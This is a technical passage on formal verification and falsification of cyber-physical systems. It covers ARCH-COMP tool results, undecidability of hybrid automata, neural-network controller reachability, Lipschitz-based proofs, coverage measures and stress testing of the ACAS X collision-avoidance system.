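The main effort is often finding invariants by hand. The theorem-proving *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of KeYmaera X on 141 nonlinear problems, with a limit of 60 seconds each. KeYmaera X proved 101 with a proof script written for each problem. With no help it proved 85, up from 59 in 2025. It also proved all eight larger case studies about trains, aircraft and robots with scripts, and five of them fully automatically. HHLPy, a prover that relies on the user to supply invariants, proved 103 of the 141 problems, and its developers had not found suitable invariants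 for most of the rest.

The rise from 59 to 85 is a gain in automation. But the changes to KeYmaera X that Mitsch and colleagues list for 2026 are a newer version of its programming language and a better benchmarking setup, so the figures do not show whether AI proof tools have reduced the work a proof takes.

### What no algorithm can decide

Many controllers switch between ways of operating, as the transmission does when it changes gear. Researchers model such systems as *hybrid automata*. A hybrid automaton has a finite list of modes, a differential equation for each mode, conditions for switching between modes, and rules that may reset variables at a switch.

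The reachability problem for hybrid automata is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can take any hybrid automaton, starting set and target set and always finish with the correct answer to whether a run can get from one set to the other. This is because a hybrid automaton can simulate any computer program, with its variables as memory and its switches as instructions. An algorithm for reachability could therefore be used to determine whether any given program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible.

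Some restricted classes are decidable, but small additions can change that. The table gives some of the results that Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan collect.

| Class of model | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| Every variable is a clock that runs at a constant rate of 1 | Yes |
| The same, but one or more clocks can pause | No |
| Each variable's rate lies in a fixed interval, and the variable resets whenever a switch changes that interval | Yes |
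| Constant rates that depend on the region of the state space, 2 variables | Yes |
| The same, 3 or more variables | No |
| Polynomial differential equations without switching, 3 or more variables | No |

Undecidability is a property of a whole class of models, so it may still be possible to verify a particular controller. A sound tool can prove many models in an undecidable class safe, but on others it will run forever or stop without an answer.

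Limiting the time makes the problem easier, because the tool no longer has to predict the system's behaviour forever. But an automaton can switch infinitely often in a finite time, like an idealised bouncing ball whose bounces get ever shorter, so the number of switches may need a limit too. Even then, a numerical method may be unable to determine whether the reachable set just touches the unsafe set or narrowly misses it.

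Accepting a small tolerance δ solves this last problem. If time, the number of switches and the range of each variable are limited, some algorithms for the usual kinds of equations always finish with one of two answers: the model is safe, or it becomes unsafe when its conditions are relaxed by at most δ. The solver dReal works this way, and Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe its use to prove that an insulin controller for patients in surgery is safe over a range of settings.

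The second answer can be a false alarm, but only for a model with almost no margin. Suppose the lane-keeping car starts at the centre and must stay strictly within 0.5 metres of it for 100 steps. It does, but constant full wind brings it within about 0.00001 metres of that boundary. If the wind limit were 0.5001 instead of 0.5, the car could violate the requirement, so an engineer would not want to rely on such a margin.

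### Neural-network controllers

Some tools prove properties of a neural network by itself, and might show, for example, that the network steers left whenever the car is to the right of the centre. Such a proof does not show that the closed loop is safe. Suppose the car is x metres to the right of the centre and one step later is at x′ = x + u, where u is the network's steering command. If the network always outputs u = −2.1x, it always steers towards the centre but overshoots, so that x′ = −1.1x. A car that starts half a metre from the centre swings from side to side and is more than 1 metre away after eight steps.

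Conversely, a network may break a rule on inputs that never occur in the closed loop, so a failed check of the network alone does not show that the car will leave its lane.

A tool analyses the closed loop by alternating between the network and the machine. At the start of each control period, it bounds the network's output over the current set of states. It then computes the states the machine can reach while holding any command within those bounds, and uses the resulting set for the next period.

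The connection between the two analyses must preserve how the command depends on the state. Suppose the car's position x lies between −1 and 1, the network's output is −0.5x with an error of at most 0.05, and each step adds that output to x. If the tool keeps only the output's range, −0.55 to 0.55, it has to allow for the possibility that a car at +1 steers further right, so the next enclosure is −1.55 to 1.55. If it keeps the formula, the next position is 0.5x with the same error, and the enclosure shrinks to −0.55 to 0.55.

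CROWN-Reach, a tool from the University of Illinois, computes such formulas by bounding each neuron's output with straight lines. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a ReLU neuron's input z lies between −1 and 3, its output is at least 0 and at most 0.75 · (z + 1). The tool combines these bounds across all the layers into linear upper and lower bounds on the command, then inserts them into a Taylor model of the machine.

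Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, on neural-network controllers, that verifying even a network alone is NP-complete. No known method solves all such problems exactly in time polynomial in the network's size. The linear bounds take much less computation, but each adds some error, and in a closed loop the errors can build up from one control period to the next.

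### Competition results for nonlinear systems

The proof categories of ARCH-COMP use different problems from the falsification category. The nonlinear category had seven problems in 2026. The table shows how many seconds each reachability tool took to prove the requirement on five of them. A dash means the tool did not prove it.

| Problem | Variables | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
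| Car following a planned path | 10 | – | 152 | 573 | 32 |
| Coupled oscillators | 5 | – | 571 | 1,028 | 0.4 |
| Enzyme model, largest starting set | 7 | 299 | 248 | 1,820 | 0.9 |
| Spacecraft approaching a station | 4 | – | 37 | 141 | 61 |
| Power grid after a fault | 15, plus 27 algebraic | – | 299 | – | – |

The number of variables does not reliably predict how hard a model is to verify. The spacecraft model has only four, but it can switch to an emergency mode at any time between minute 120 and minute 150. Ariadne had to follow a separate branch for each possible switch and could not merge them, so it never finished. On the power grid, DynIbex covered only half a second of the required five seconds.

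Some successes also took considerable manual work. For the oscillators, CORA's developers split the starting set into 13 pieces and added two artificial boundaries where the tool could shrink its enclosure, which would otherwise have grown out of control.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025) gives the previous year's times. JuliaReach improved most, from 168 to 32 seconds on the planned path and from 3,810 to 217 seconds on the hardest version of the chemical reaction. Its developers had revised its code and found better settings. CORA's times hardly changed, and Ariadne failed on the oscillators and the spacecraft in both years.

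Safety can be proved for much larger systems when they are linear, because a linear step turns a zonotope into another zonotope exactly. The linear category in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) includes a model of heat spreading through a block. The tool CORA solved a version with 125,000 variables in 1,193 seconds, but no tool solved the version with a million variables.

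Althoff and colleagues also included random problems that the developers could not see in advance, because most users lack the time or knowledge to tune a tool by hand. CORA solved all six, including one with 5,000 variables, which took 27 seconds. JuliaReach solved the three smallest, which had up to 100 variables. Results on problems that developers have already seen may therefore overstate what a new user can achieve.

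### Competition results for neural-network controllers

The 2026 category for neural-network controllers had 12 problems and four tools. The networks were small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The table gives times in seconds for eight of the problems. "Unproved" means the tool could not prove the stated requirement, and a dash means there is no result.

| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
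|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | unproved |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | unproved | 67 | 825 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 | 135 | unproved |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | unproved | unproved | – |
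| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unproved | – | unproved |

Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces accounts for much of the longest running time. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six variables, which is a trillionth of the volume. A successful proof is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the starting set it covers.

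The two navigation controllers do the same job. Developers trained the first on individual states, as usual, and the second on whole sets of states, which makes its output less sensitive to small changes. CORA proved the second safe about 180 times faster than the first. Engineers can therefore shorten the time a proof takes by choosing a different training method, but they need to plan for the proof before training begins.

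The pole controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so its analysis passes through the network 500 times, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this frequency makes the enclosures too large. CORA did prove the requirement for a smaller starting set, 40% as wide in each of the four variables and about 2.6% of the original volume.

No tool solved the docking problem in full. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its nonlinear requirement, a speed limit that rises with distance from the target. The margin is also thin, because at the nearest allowed starting point the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of starting velocities, which makes that margin much wider.

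Some controllers were unsafe, and the tools showed this much faster than they completed most of the harder proofs. JuliaReach started a simple aeroplane model with 12 variables from the highest value of every variable and found a violation within seven control periods. The double pendulum's "more robust" controller, which had to meet a different requirement from the "less robust" one, also failed. An aircraft collision avoidance system failed for some of its starting climb rates.

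On most problems, CORA first runs random simulations. If one shows a violation, CORA uses reachability analysis to enclose that single run, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors and so does not prove the violation. If none does, CORA tries to prove safety for the whole set of starting states.

The returning tools solved almost exactly the same cases in 2026 as in 2025. The main change was again in JuliaReach, which cut its time on the "less robust" double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. A separate section covers proofs about aircraft collision avoidance.

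### What a proof still assumes

A proof covers every run of a model, but only under the premises on which it rests.

Sasaki and colleagues report conflicting results for the same pendulum controller. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it meets its requirement if the motor holds each command for 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can only analyse a network that updates its command continuously, and under that assumption the controller fails the requirement. Both results can be right because they concern different models. A later section covers how well such models match real machines.

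A proof covers only the disturbances it assumes. The proof for the lane-keeping car requires the crosswind to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. A steady wind of 1.2 would eventually push the car more than 1 metre from the centre. A tool may also consider fewer disturbances than the problem allows. In the planned-path problem, disturbances may change at any moment, but JuliaReach treats them as unknown constants. Its proof, which took 32 seconds, therefore covers fewer situations than CORA's, which took 152 seconds.

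Geretti and colleagues describe the unsafe states of the coupled oscillators as "y₁,₂ ≥ 2.75". The version of this requirement written for KeYmaera X forbids only states in which both values reach 2.75 at once. If an engineer wanted neither oscillator to reach that value, even a correct proof of this version would not be enough, because it would not rule out one oscillator reaching 2.75 alone.

A programming mistake or a rounding error can make a verification tool accept a false claim. Ariadne, DynIbex and JuliaReach account for rounding errors by including them in their enclosures. KeYmaera X relies on external arithmetic solvers and does not check their results. It does compare the statement it has proved with the one the user entered, and in 2026 this check caught a bug. After the move to the new version of its programming language, KeYmaera X completed a proof for the planned-path problem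 but rejected it because the final statement no longer matched the original.

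## Turning a finite set of runs into a proof

Passing runs leave gaps between the inputs they test. A tester can close these gaps with one more premise, a known limit on how fast the outcome changes with the input. Suppose the robustness value changes by at most L per unit of distance between two inputs:

|ρ(x) − ρ(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The *Lipschitz constant* L bounds how much a run's value can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the run from x has the value m, an input at distance d from x has a value of at least m − L · d, which is positive as long as d is less than m/L. One passing run therefore proves that every input within that distance of x is safe. If the neighbourhoods of all the runs together cover the input range, the runs prove that every input in the range is safe.

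### How many runs a proof takes

Let the input range be a unit cube, with every value between 0 and 1, and let L be 1. We measure distance in the *maximum norm*, which is the largest difference in any single value. A run with a robustness value just above 0.1 then covers a cube with sides of 0.2. Five such cubes fit along each side of the range, with tested inputs at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Covering the whole range takes 5² = 25 runs in two dimensions and 5^10 = 9,765,625 runs in ten, or 113 days at one second per run.

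A cleverer arrangement of the points cannot reduce these numbers. Donzé and Maler, in *Systematic Simulation using Sensitivity Analysis*, use the *dispersion* of a set of tests, which is the largest distance from any input to the nearest tested one. For N points in n dimensions, the lowest possible dispersion is

1 / (2 · ⌊N^(1/n)⌋)

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 24 points in two dimensions, √24 rounds down to 4, so some input is at least 0.125 from every test, which is too far.

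The proof needs fewer runs if some have larger margins. A single run at the centre with a value above 0.5 would cover the whole cube in any number of dimensions. Donzé and Maler therefore start with one run and split a cube into 2^n smaller ones only if its run does not cover it.

Suppose the robustness value is 0.001 plus the largest input value, and the tester knows only that L is at most 2. Because the margin is small only near one corner of the cube, splitting proves safety with 37 runs in two dimensions and 9,217 in ten, while an even grid would need about 251,000 and 10^27. If the robustness value is instead 0.001 plus the first input value, the margin is small along an entire side of the cube, and splitting takes more than 10^24 runs in ten dimensions.

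As the margin m approaches zero, so does the distance m/L that a run covers. On an even grid, a margin ten times smaller requires 10^n times as many runs. If the worst allowed input has a value of exactly zero, no finite number of runs is enough. Donzé and Maler's algorithm therefore takes a tolerance δ and can return "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain". They tried it on a system with 50 variables, two of them with uncertain starting values, and a limit on one variable. With the limit at 2.6, one run proved the system safe. With the limit at 2.5, the algorithm returned "uncertain" after 25 runs when δ was 0.1, and found a violation after 63 runs when δ was 0.01.

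### Where the limit comes from

To find L, the tester can first work out how far apart two runs can drift. If no output differs by more than d between two runs at any moment, the minima and maxima in the robustness value also differ by at most d, as long as the atoms are simple margins such as 120 − v.

Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, use a *discrepancy function* β(x, x′, t), an upper bound on the distance at time t between the runs that start at x and x′. The bound shrinks to zero as the starts approach each other. A tool simulates one run and widens it by β into a tube that contains every run from the surrounding starts. If the tube avoids the unsafe set, all those starts are safe. If a piece of the tube lies entirely in the unsafe set, the system is unsafe. Otherwise, the tool splits the starting set and tries again. They show that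 this procedure always finishes if the system is unsafe or if some positive distance separates the reachable set from the unsafe set.

The simplest discrepancy function is ‖x − x′‖ · e^(ct), where c is a Lipschitz constant of the model's differential equation. This bound is correct but often too loose to be useful. For dx/dt = −x, c is 1, so the bound after ten seconds is 22,026 times the initial distance, while the actual distance has shrunk to about 0.00005 of its initial value.

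Fan and Mitra derive a much tighter limit from the equations:

1. Simulate one run with guaranteed error bounds and divide it into short steps of length τ.
2. For one step, use the crude limit to find a region that contains all the neighbouring runs.
3. Over that region, compute the *Jacobian* J, the matrix of how strongly each variable affects each variable's rate of change. Find an upper bound b on the eigenvalues of (J + Jᵀ)/2.
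4. The distance between two runs changes by a factor of at most e^(bτ) during the step. Carry the result into the next step.

For dx/dt = −x, b is −1, which is the true rate of shrinking. Oscillating systems need an extra step, a change of coordinates. With dx/dt = 3y and dy/dt = −x, the runs circle forever without drifting apart, but b is 1, which again allows the distance between them to grow by a factor of 22,026 after ten seconds. Changing coordinates reduces the allowed factor to √3 at all times.

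The same idea works for outside signals. In the lane-keeping example from the previous section, two runs with the same wind get 10% closer at each step, and a difference of 0.5 in the wind separates them by at most 5 centimetres per step. A run from the centre without wind stays at zero, and every other allowed run is therefore within 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.9^k metres of it after k steps. One run and a correct limit on how far apart runs can get are thus enough to prove the same interval that reachability analysis gave.

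*Sensitivity analysis* is an alternative that needs less computation. Donzé and Maler compute a matrix s(t) alongside each run, which describes how the state at time t responds to a tiny change in the starting state. A run that starts ε away is then at most about ‖s(t)‖ · ε away at time t. This bound is exact for linear equations, even with added terms that depend only on time. For other equations, it can be wrong by up to M · ε², and the tester usually does not know M. A "safe" result is then approximate, even though it comes from the model's equations. Donzé later built sensitivity analysis into Breach, the falsification tool discussed earlier.

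### Jumps at mode switches

Suppose an automatic brake engages only if the gap to the car ahead is below 20 metres. From a gap of 19.99 metres, the car stops with 3 metres to spare. From 20.01 metres, it does not brake and ends up 1 metre too far forward. The robustness value changes by 4 over a distance of 0.02, so L would have to be at least 200. Pairs of starting gaps closer to 20 metres, one on each side, would require ever larger values, so no finite L exists and the covering argument fails there, however densely the tester samples.

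Hybrid automata, as Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan define them, have a Lipschitz constant within each mode, so a tool can apply a discrepancy function to one mode at a time and use the part of the tube where a switch can occur as the starting set for the next mode. But the tube over-approximates the runs, so it may meet a switching condition that no run meets, and the tool then has to follow a switch that never happens. *Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs* (2018) describes these spurious transitions as the main complication in extending the method to systems with modes.

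### A fuel controller proved safe from about 50 runs

In *Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge*, Duggirala, Fan and colleagues added Fan and Mitra's method to a tool called C2E2 and applied it to an engine's fuel controller. The model comes from the same benchmark suite as the fuel controller in the falsification competition but is a simpler version, with four modes and polynomial equations. The controller has to keep the ratio of air to fuel near 14.7 in most modes and near 12.5 in power mode. The table gives seven of the ten results.

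| Requirement on the air-fuel ratio | Result | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: within 20% of 14.7 | Proved | 50 | 10 min 21 s |
| Startup: within 2% of 14.7 | Violated | 2 | 24 s |
| Normal mode: within 5% of 14.7 | Proved | 50 | 10 min 28 s |
| Power mode: within 20% of 12.5 | Proved | 53 | 11 min 12 s |
| Power mode: within 10% of 12.5 | Violated | 4 | 43 s |
| Power mode: within 5% of 12.5 after 1 second | Proved | 53 | 11 min 35 s |
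| Power mode: within 5% of 12.5 after half a second | Violated | 4 | 45 s |

Duggirala and colleagues believe this was the first verification of any model in the suite. Flow*, a reachability tool for polynomial equations, could not verify the same model.

The proof needs only about 50 runs partly because it covers few unknowns. The starting states fill a small ball that represents measurement error, and the driver's behaviour is fixed. Duggirala and colleagues chose two sets of driver behaviours that visit all the modes and worked out the timing of the switches for each. The proof does not cover a driver who presses the pedal differently, whereas a falsification tool would search over the pedal signal. C2E2 also could not handle the time delays and lookup tables in the more realistic versions of the model.

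### Learning the limit from runs

C2E2 needs the model's equations, which a black-box tester does not have. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, estimate the discrepancy function from simulations instead. Their tool, DryVR, assumes that it has the form

β(x, x′, t) = ‖x − x′‖ · K · e^(γt)

Taking logarithms turns this bound into a straight line. For each pair of runs and each moment, DryVR computes the factor by which the distance between them has grown since the start and plots its logarithm against time. It then looks for a low line on or above all the points. The line's slope is γ, and its height at time zero is ln K. DryVR fits a separate line for each mode. The user supplies a graph of the allowed switches between modes and the time intervals in which they can occur.

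A line above all the sampled points may still be below others. According to Fan and colleagues' formula, (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) random points are enough to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that less than a share ε of all points lie above the line. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 300 points. This is the zero-failure bound again, and it requires a line chosen in advance. Because DryVR fits the line's two numbers to the same points, the scenario approach is more appropriate, and it requires 473. Both formulas also require independent points, and DryVR's are not independent, because it takes hundreds or thousands from each run and compares the same runs in several pairs.

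Fan and colleagues checked the fit on 1,000 fresh runs per mode. Lines fitted to more than 10 runs lay on or above 96% of the points, and lines fitted to more than 20 runs lay on or above over 99.9%. On a laptop, DryVR classified an automatic transmission as safe in 109 seconds and an overtaking manoeuvre as safe in 208. When the other car started closer, DryVR found a collision risk in 153 seconds.

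Even so, "safe" means something different here than in C2E2. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) states DryVR's guarantees on the assumption that the discrepancy function is correct, which sampling makes only probable. The remaining 0.1% of points may well belong to the runs that drift apart fastest, which are the most likely to reach an unsafe state.

Estimating L directly from robustness values has the same weakness, because the largest slope in a sample is only a lower bound on L, and a proof needs an upper bound. Suppose runs at inputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 all have robustness 0.1. The steepest slope between them is zero, which suggests that every input is safe. But the robustness could fall to −0.1 at 0.40 and return to 0.1 by 0.41, in which case the true L would be at least 20.

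### A proof for slightly weaker disturbances

For stable linear systems, the search in *Sampling-Based Resolution-Complete Algorithms for Safety Falsification of Linear Systems* (Bhatia and Frazzoli, 2008) always ends with either a counterexample or a proof that no disturbance up to a chosen fraction of full strength can produce one.

The search divides the possible states into small cells. Wind at full strength moves the lane-keeping car 5 centimetres per step, and wind at 90% strength moves it 4.5 centimetres. If wind of up to 90% strength can bring the car to one point in a cell 5 millimetres wide, the remaining 10% is enough to reach any other point in that cell. The search can therefore mark the whole cell as reachable after a single run, and it has only finitely many cells to check. The proof covers unlimited time. But if the search uses up to 99% of the wind's strength, the cells have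 to be a tenth as wide, and at full strength their width would be zero.

### Coverage measures

Without a usable L, testers can still measure how evenly their tests fill a space. The best-known measure is the *star discrepancy*, which despite its name has nothing to do with discrepancy functions. Take k test points in a box B, and consider every smaller box J that shares B's lowest corner. The star discrepancy is the largest difference, over all such boxes, between the share of points in J and J's share of the volume:

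D* = max over J of | (points in J)/k − vol(J)/vol(B) |

Dreossi, Dang and colleagues define coverage as 1 − D*, where D* is the star discrepancy, in *Efficient Guiding Strategies for Testing of Temporal Properties of Hybrid Systems*. Five points at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have a star discrepancy of 0.1 and therefore a coverage of 90%.

High coverage does not prove safety, because a small untested region hardly changes the measure. The drone in an earlier example failed in gusts between 2.00 and 2.04 metres per second, or 0.1% of the input range. Tests that skip exactly this band but are otherwise perfectly even have a coverage of at least 99.9%. Dispersion is more useful for a proof because it limits the size of the gaps. In ten dimensions, 10,000 random points usually have a star discrepancy well below 0.1, but their dispersion is at least 0.25, so with L = 1, a proof would need some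 runs with values above 0.25.

Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*, measure coverage of the inputs instead of the states, since some states may be impossible to reach. They divide the input range into cells and compute

log(visited cells) / log(all cells)

The logarithms keep the number readable in high dimensions but also make it easy to misread. With 10 cells along each of ten dimensions, 100,000 runs, each in a different cell, give 50% coverage, although they visit only 0.001% of the cells.

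Their search favours unvisited cells and regions with low robustness values, then runs CMA-ES from the most promising inputs. On a transmission requirement with ten control values, this combined search found a violation with all four random seeds, each time within 29 minutes. CMA-ES alone succeeded with two seeds, and random sampling of unvisited cells succeeded with none. On an industrial fuel-cell model, the combined search and uniform random sampling each succeeded with three of four seeds. With cells five times narrower, the combined search succeeded with only one. Coverage therefore seems to help mainly by moving a search away from local minima, and a poor choice of cell size can undo the benefit.

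Adimoolam and colleagues also prove that their search eventually finds a counterexample if the outputs depend continuously on the inputs, every input close enough to the counterexample also fails, and the cells are small enough. A tester does not know in advance how small the cells must be. For the transmission, the cells were 4 units wide, which gives about 400 billion cells.

Dreossi and colleagues combined star discrepancy with robustness in a tool called RRT-Rex. It grows a tree of partial simulations towards poorly covered states and gives priority to branches with low robustness values. They compared it with S-TaLiRo in ten trials per requirement. On a fuel controller, RRT-Rex found violations of two limits on the air-fuel ratio after an average of 185 and 291 tree extensions, while S-TaLiRo found none in 5,000 runs per trial. On a third requirement, which concerns the average error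 at one precise moment, S-TaLiRo found a violation after 10 runs and RRT-Rex found none.

Both tools, with their default settings, missed a violation in a model that chooses its operating mode from nine input signals. Dreossi and colleagues knew from the model's structure that the violation occurs when eight of the signals are each in a particular tenth of their range at the same moment. Randomly chosen values have a 1 in 100 million chance of meeting that condition.

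## One system examined by every method: aircraft collision avoidance

Airliners carry a device that warns pilots when another aircraft comes dangerously close and advises them to climb or descend. Airlines began widely installing the current device, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), in the mid-1990s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later led development of a successor, ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. Engineers examined ACAS X and its prototypes by random simulation, guided search, mathematical proof and flight tests, so the methods can be compared on one system.

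TCAS applies if-then rules to straight-line projections of both flight paths. ACAS X instead looks up a score for each possible advisory in a large table and issues the one with the best score. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the designers computed this table backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For each situation, they worked out what was likely to follow each advisory. They penalized collisions heavily, and alerting the pilots or reversing an earlier advisory less so. In flight, the sensors are imprecise, so the program averages the scores over a weighted set of possible situations. It then adds penalties, called *online costs*, for factors the table leaves out, such as nearness to the ground.

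In these tests, a failure is a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues estimate that such an event has a less than 10% chance of being an actual collision.

No collision avoidance system can prevent near-collisions for every input. If two aircraft start one second from a head-on collision, no advisory can separate them in time. A single counterexample therefore reveals little about ACAS X. Its testers wanted to know how often near-collisions happen and whether better advice would have prevented them.

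### Random encounters from radar data

To estimate how often near-collisions happen, testers need an operating distribution. For aircraft, this is an *encounter model*, which describes how aircraft fly when they come close to each other. Researchers built such models from the encounters in nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They fitted two Bayesian networks, which are probability models that represent how variables depend on each other, such as how aircraft tend to fly faster at higher altitudes. One network generates the starting positions and speeds, and the other generates the changes from one time step to the next.

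If both aircraft are in contact with air traffic control, the model generates their paths together, because a controller's instructions to one often depend on the other. For aircraft whose pilots fly by sight, it generates each path separately.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulations that compared TCAS version 7.1 with version 0.10.3 of ACAS Xa, the ACAS X variant for airliners. LLCEM, SAVAL and SA01 are separate collections of encounters, and LLCEM is named after a radar-based model.

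| Measure | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collision probability, LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.179 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ | 20% |
| Near-collision probability, SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.361 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.627 × 10⁻⁴ | 17% |
| Near-collision probability, SA01 | 100,000 | 4.106 × 10⁻² | 1.873 × 10⁻² | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
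| Encounters with an altitude crossing | 293,101 | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
| Reversed advisories | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

If every SAVAL encounter has the same weight, the rates correspond to about 32,800 near-collisions with TCAS and 27,300 with ACAS Xa. Chance could produce a difference of a few hundred, but not 5,500. The choice of encounters affects the result far more than sampling error does, since the reduction in near-collisions ranges from 17% to 54% across the three collections. The rates are per encounter, so converting them to a risk per flight hour would require knowing how often such encounters occur.

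ACAS Xa halved alerts while reducing near-collisions. This is the strongest evidence in its favour, because a system can easily reduce one by increasing the other. But ACAS Xa may still do worse than TCAS in particular encounters, even if it does better on average.

### Searching over random seeds

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely run that ends in a failure. Lee and colleagues applied it to a prototype that the FAA supplied as a compiled program, whose internal state they could not read or set. They controlled only the seed of the simulator's random-number generator, choosing a new one for each simulated second.

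All aircraft in the simulator carried ACAS X, and only the pilots' intended flying was random. The sensors had no noise. Pilots complied exactly with every advisory, but only after a delay. They kept flying as they had intended for 5 seconds after a first advisory, and they kept following the previous advisory for 3 seconds after a later change.

A seed has no meaningful neighbours, because seed 1,001 may produce completely different flying from seed 1,002. Making small changes to a seed, as simulated annealing would, is therefore useless. Lee and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which keeps the opening seconds of promising runs and varies what follows. The simulator repeats exactly when it gets the same seeds, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying them. Each run goes through these steps:

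1. At a point that the search has visited N times, it tries a new random seed if it has tried fewer than 0.5 · N^0.85 seeds there.
2. It then picks the seed with the highest value of Q + 100 · √(ln N / n). Q is the average return after that seed, and n is how often the search has used it.
3. When the run reaches a point outside the tree, the search adds that point and uses random seeds until the run ends.
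4. It updates the averages along the path and saves the path if it has the highest return so far.

The square root favours seeds that the search has rarely tried. The limit in step 1 forces the search to reuse old seeds, because otherwise it would draw a new one every time and never learn which are good. After the 2,000 runs allotted to each two-aircraft encounter, the search has tried about 320 different seeds for the first second.

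The return combines likelihood with miss distance. Each second adds the logarithm of the probability density of what the pilots did. A near-collision at the end adds a fixed reward, and any other ending subtracts the smallest distance between the aircraft. If the fixed reward is zero, a near-collision with a total log-likelihood of −40 scores −40, while a more likely run, at −20, that misses by 300 feet scores −320. Near-collisions differ in score only by their likelihood, so the search does not favor worse failures, unlike a search for the lowest robustness value.

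This return has its own scale problem, because the weight it gives to distance depends on the unit. Bringing the aircraft one foot closer raises the return as much as multiplying the likelihood by 2.7 if distance is in feet, but only as much as multiplying it by 1.36 if distance is in metres.

### What the stress tests found

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues drew starting positions that were likely to lead to a near-collision, so this result is not an estimate of risk. The result also does not show that the other 82 starts were safe.

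In one case, ACAS X told one aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before its pilot responded. The climb therefore began from below the other aircraft, and ACAS X reversed the advisory too late. In other cases, an aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate, or a pilot flew against the advisory during the response delay. Some near-collisions followed a sudden dive or climb towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely. Lee and colleagues think such manoeuvres are even rarer than the model predicts, because ACAS X gives pilots an earlier traffic alert, whose effect the simulator leaves out.

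They also simulated three aircraft converging on one point and found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In several of these, all three aircraft received the same target climb rate, so they came closer without gaining vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each of the three had received conflicting messages from the other two. Normally, only one aircraft receives conflicting messages, and it stays level while the others go around it.

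Lee and colleagues then gave tree search and plain Monte Carlo sampling equal computing time on a laptop, again using 100 two-aircraft encounters. Tree search found more near-collisions as the time increased, while plain sampling found none at any time limit. Comparing them at equal time is fair because tree search does extra work between simulations. But the experiment included no other guided method, so it does not show that tree search is the best method. It also fixed each encounter's starting position, whereas large simulation campaigns draw a new one for every run. In those campaigns, at the LLCEM rate for ACAS Xa, about one encounter in 5,700 ends in a near-collision.

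Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) argue in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that finding the most likely failure is useful because no other failure can be more likely. This argument holds only if the search has found that failure. They acknowledge that the method can settle on a local optimum and that it needs accurate models.

### Failures in one system but not the other

To find encounters where ACAS X fails and TCAS does not, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side with the same seeds. The pilots behave identically in both until the systems give different advice. If ACAS X has a near-collision and TCAS misses by d feet, the return is

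R + d + log-likelihood of the ACAS X run + log-likelihood of the TCAS run

R is the fixed reward for a failure. It has to be large, because otherwise the search could score well by steering the TCAS aircraft far apart without making ACAS X fail.

Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starts and kept the ten best runs from each. In 28 of the 27,000 runs, from 10 different starts, version 0.10.3 of ACAS Xa had a near-collision that TCAS avoided. With the roles reversed, TCAS had a near-collision that ACAS Xa avoided in 39 runs from 22 starts. The researchers find it reassuring that these results agree with the random simulations. The number of starts is the better comparison, because runs from the same start can be nearly identical. But a split of 10 to 22 is only borderline evidence of a difference, and the search may work better on one system than on the other.

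In one run, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS alerted both pilots early enough, but ACAS Xa alerted too late for the aircraft to level off in time. Later alerting is one reason ACAS Xa produces fewer unnecessary alerts, so this failure shows one drawback of that improvement. TCAS did worse in another run. It told two aircraft to manoeuvre just as they crossed in altitude, then reversed its advice. Because of the response delays, they crossed three times and had a near-collision.

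### Proving which advice is safe

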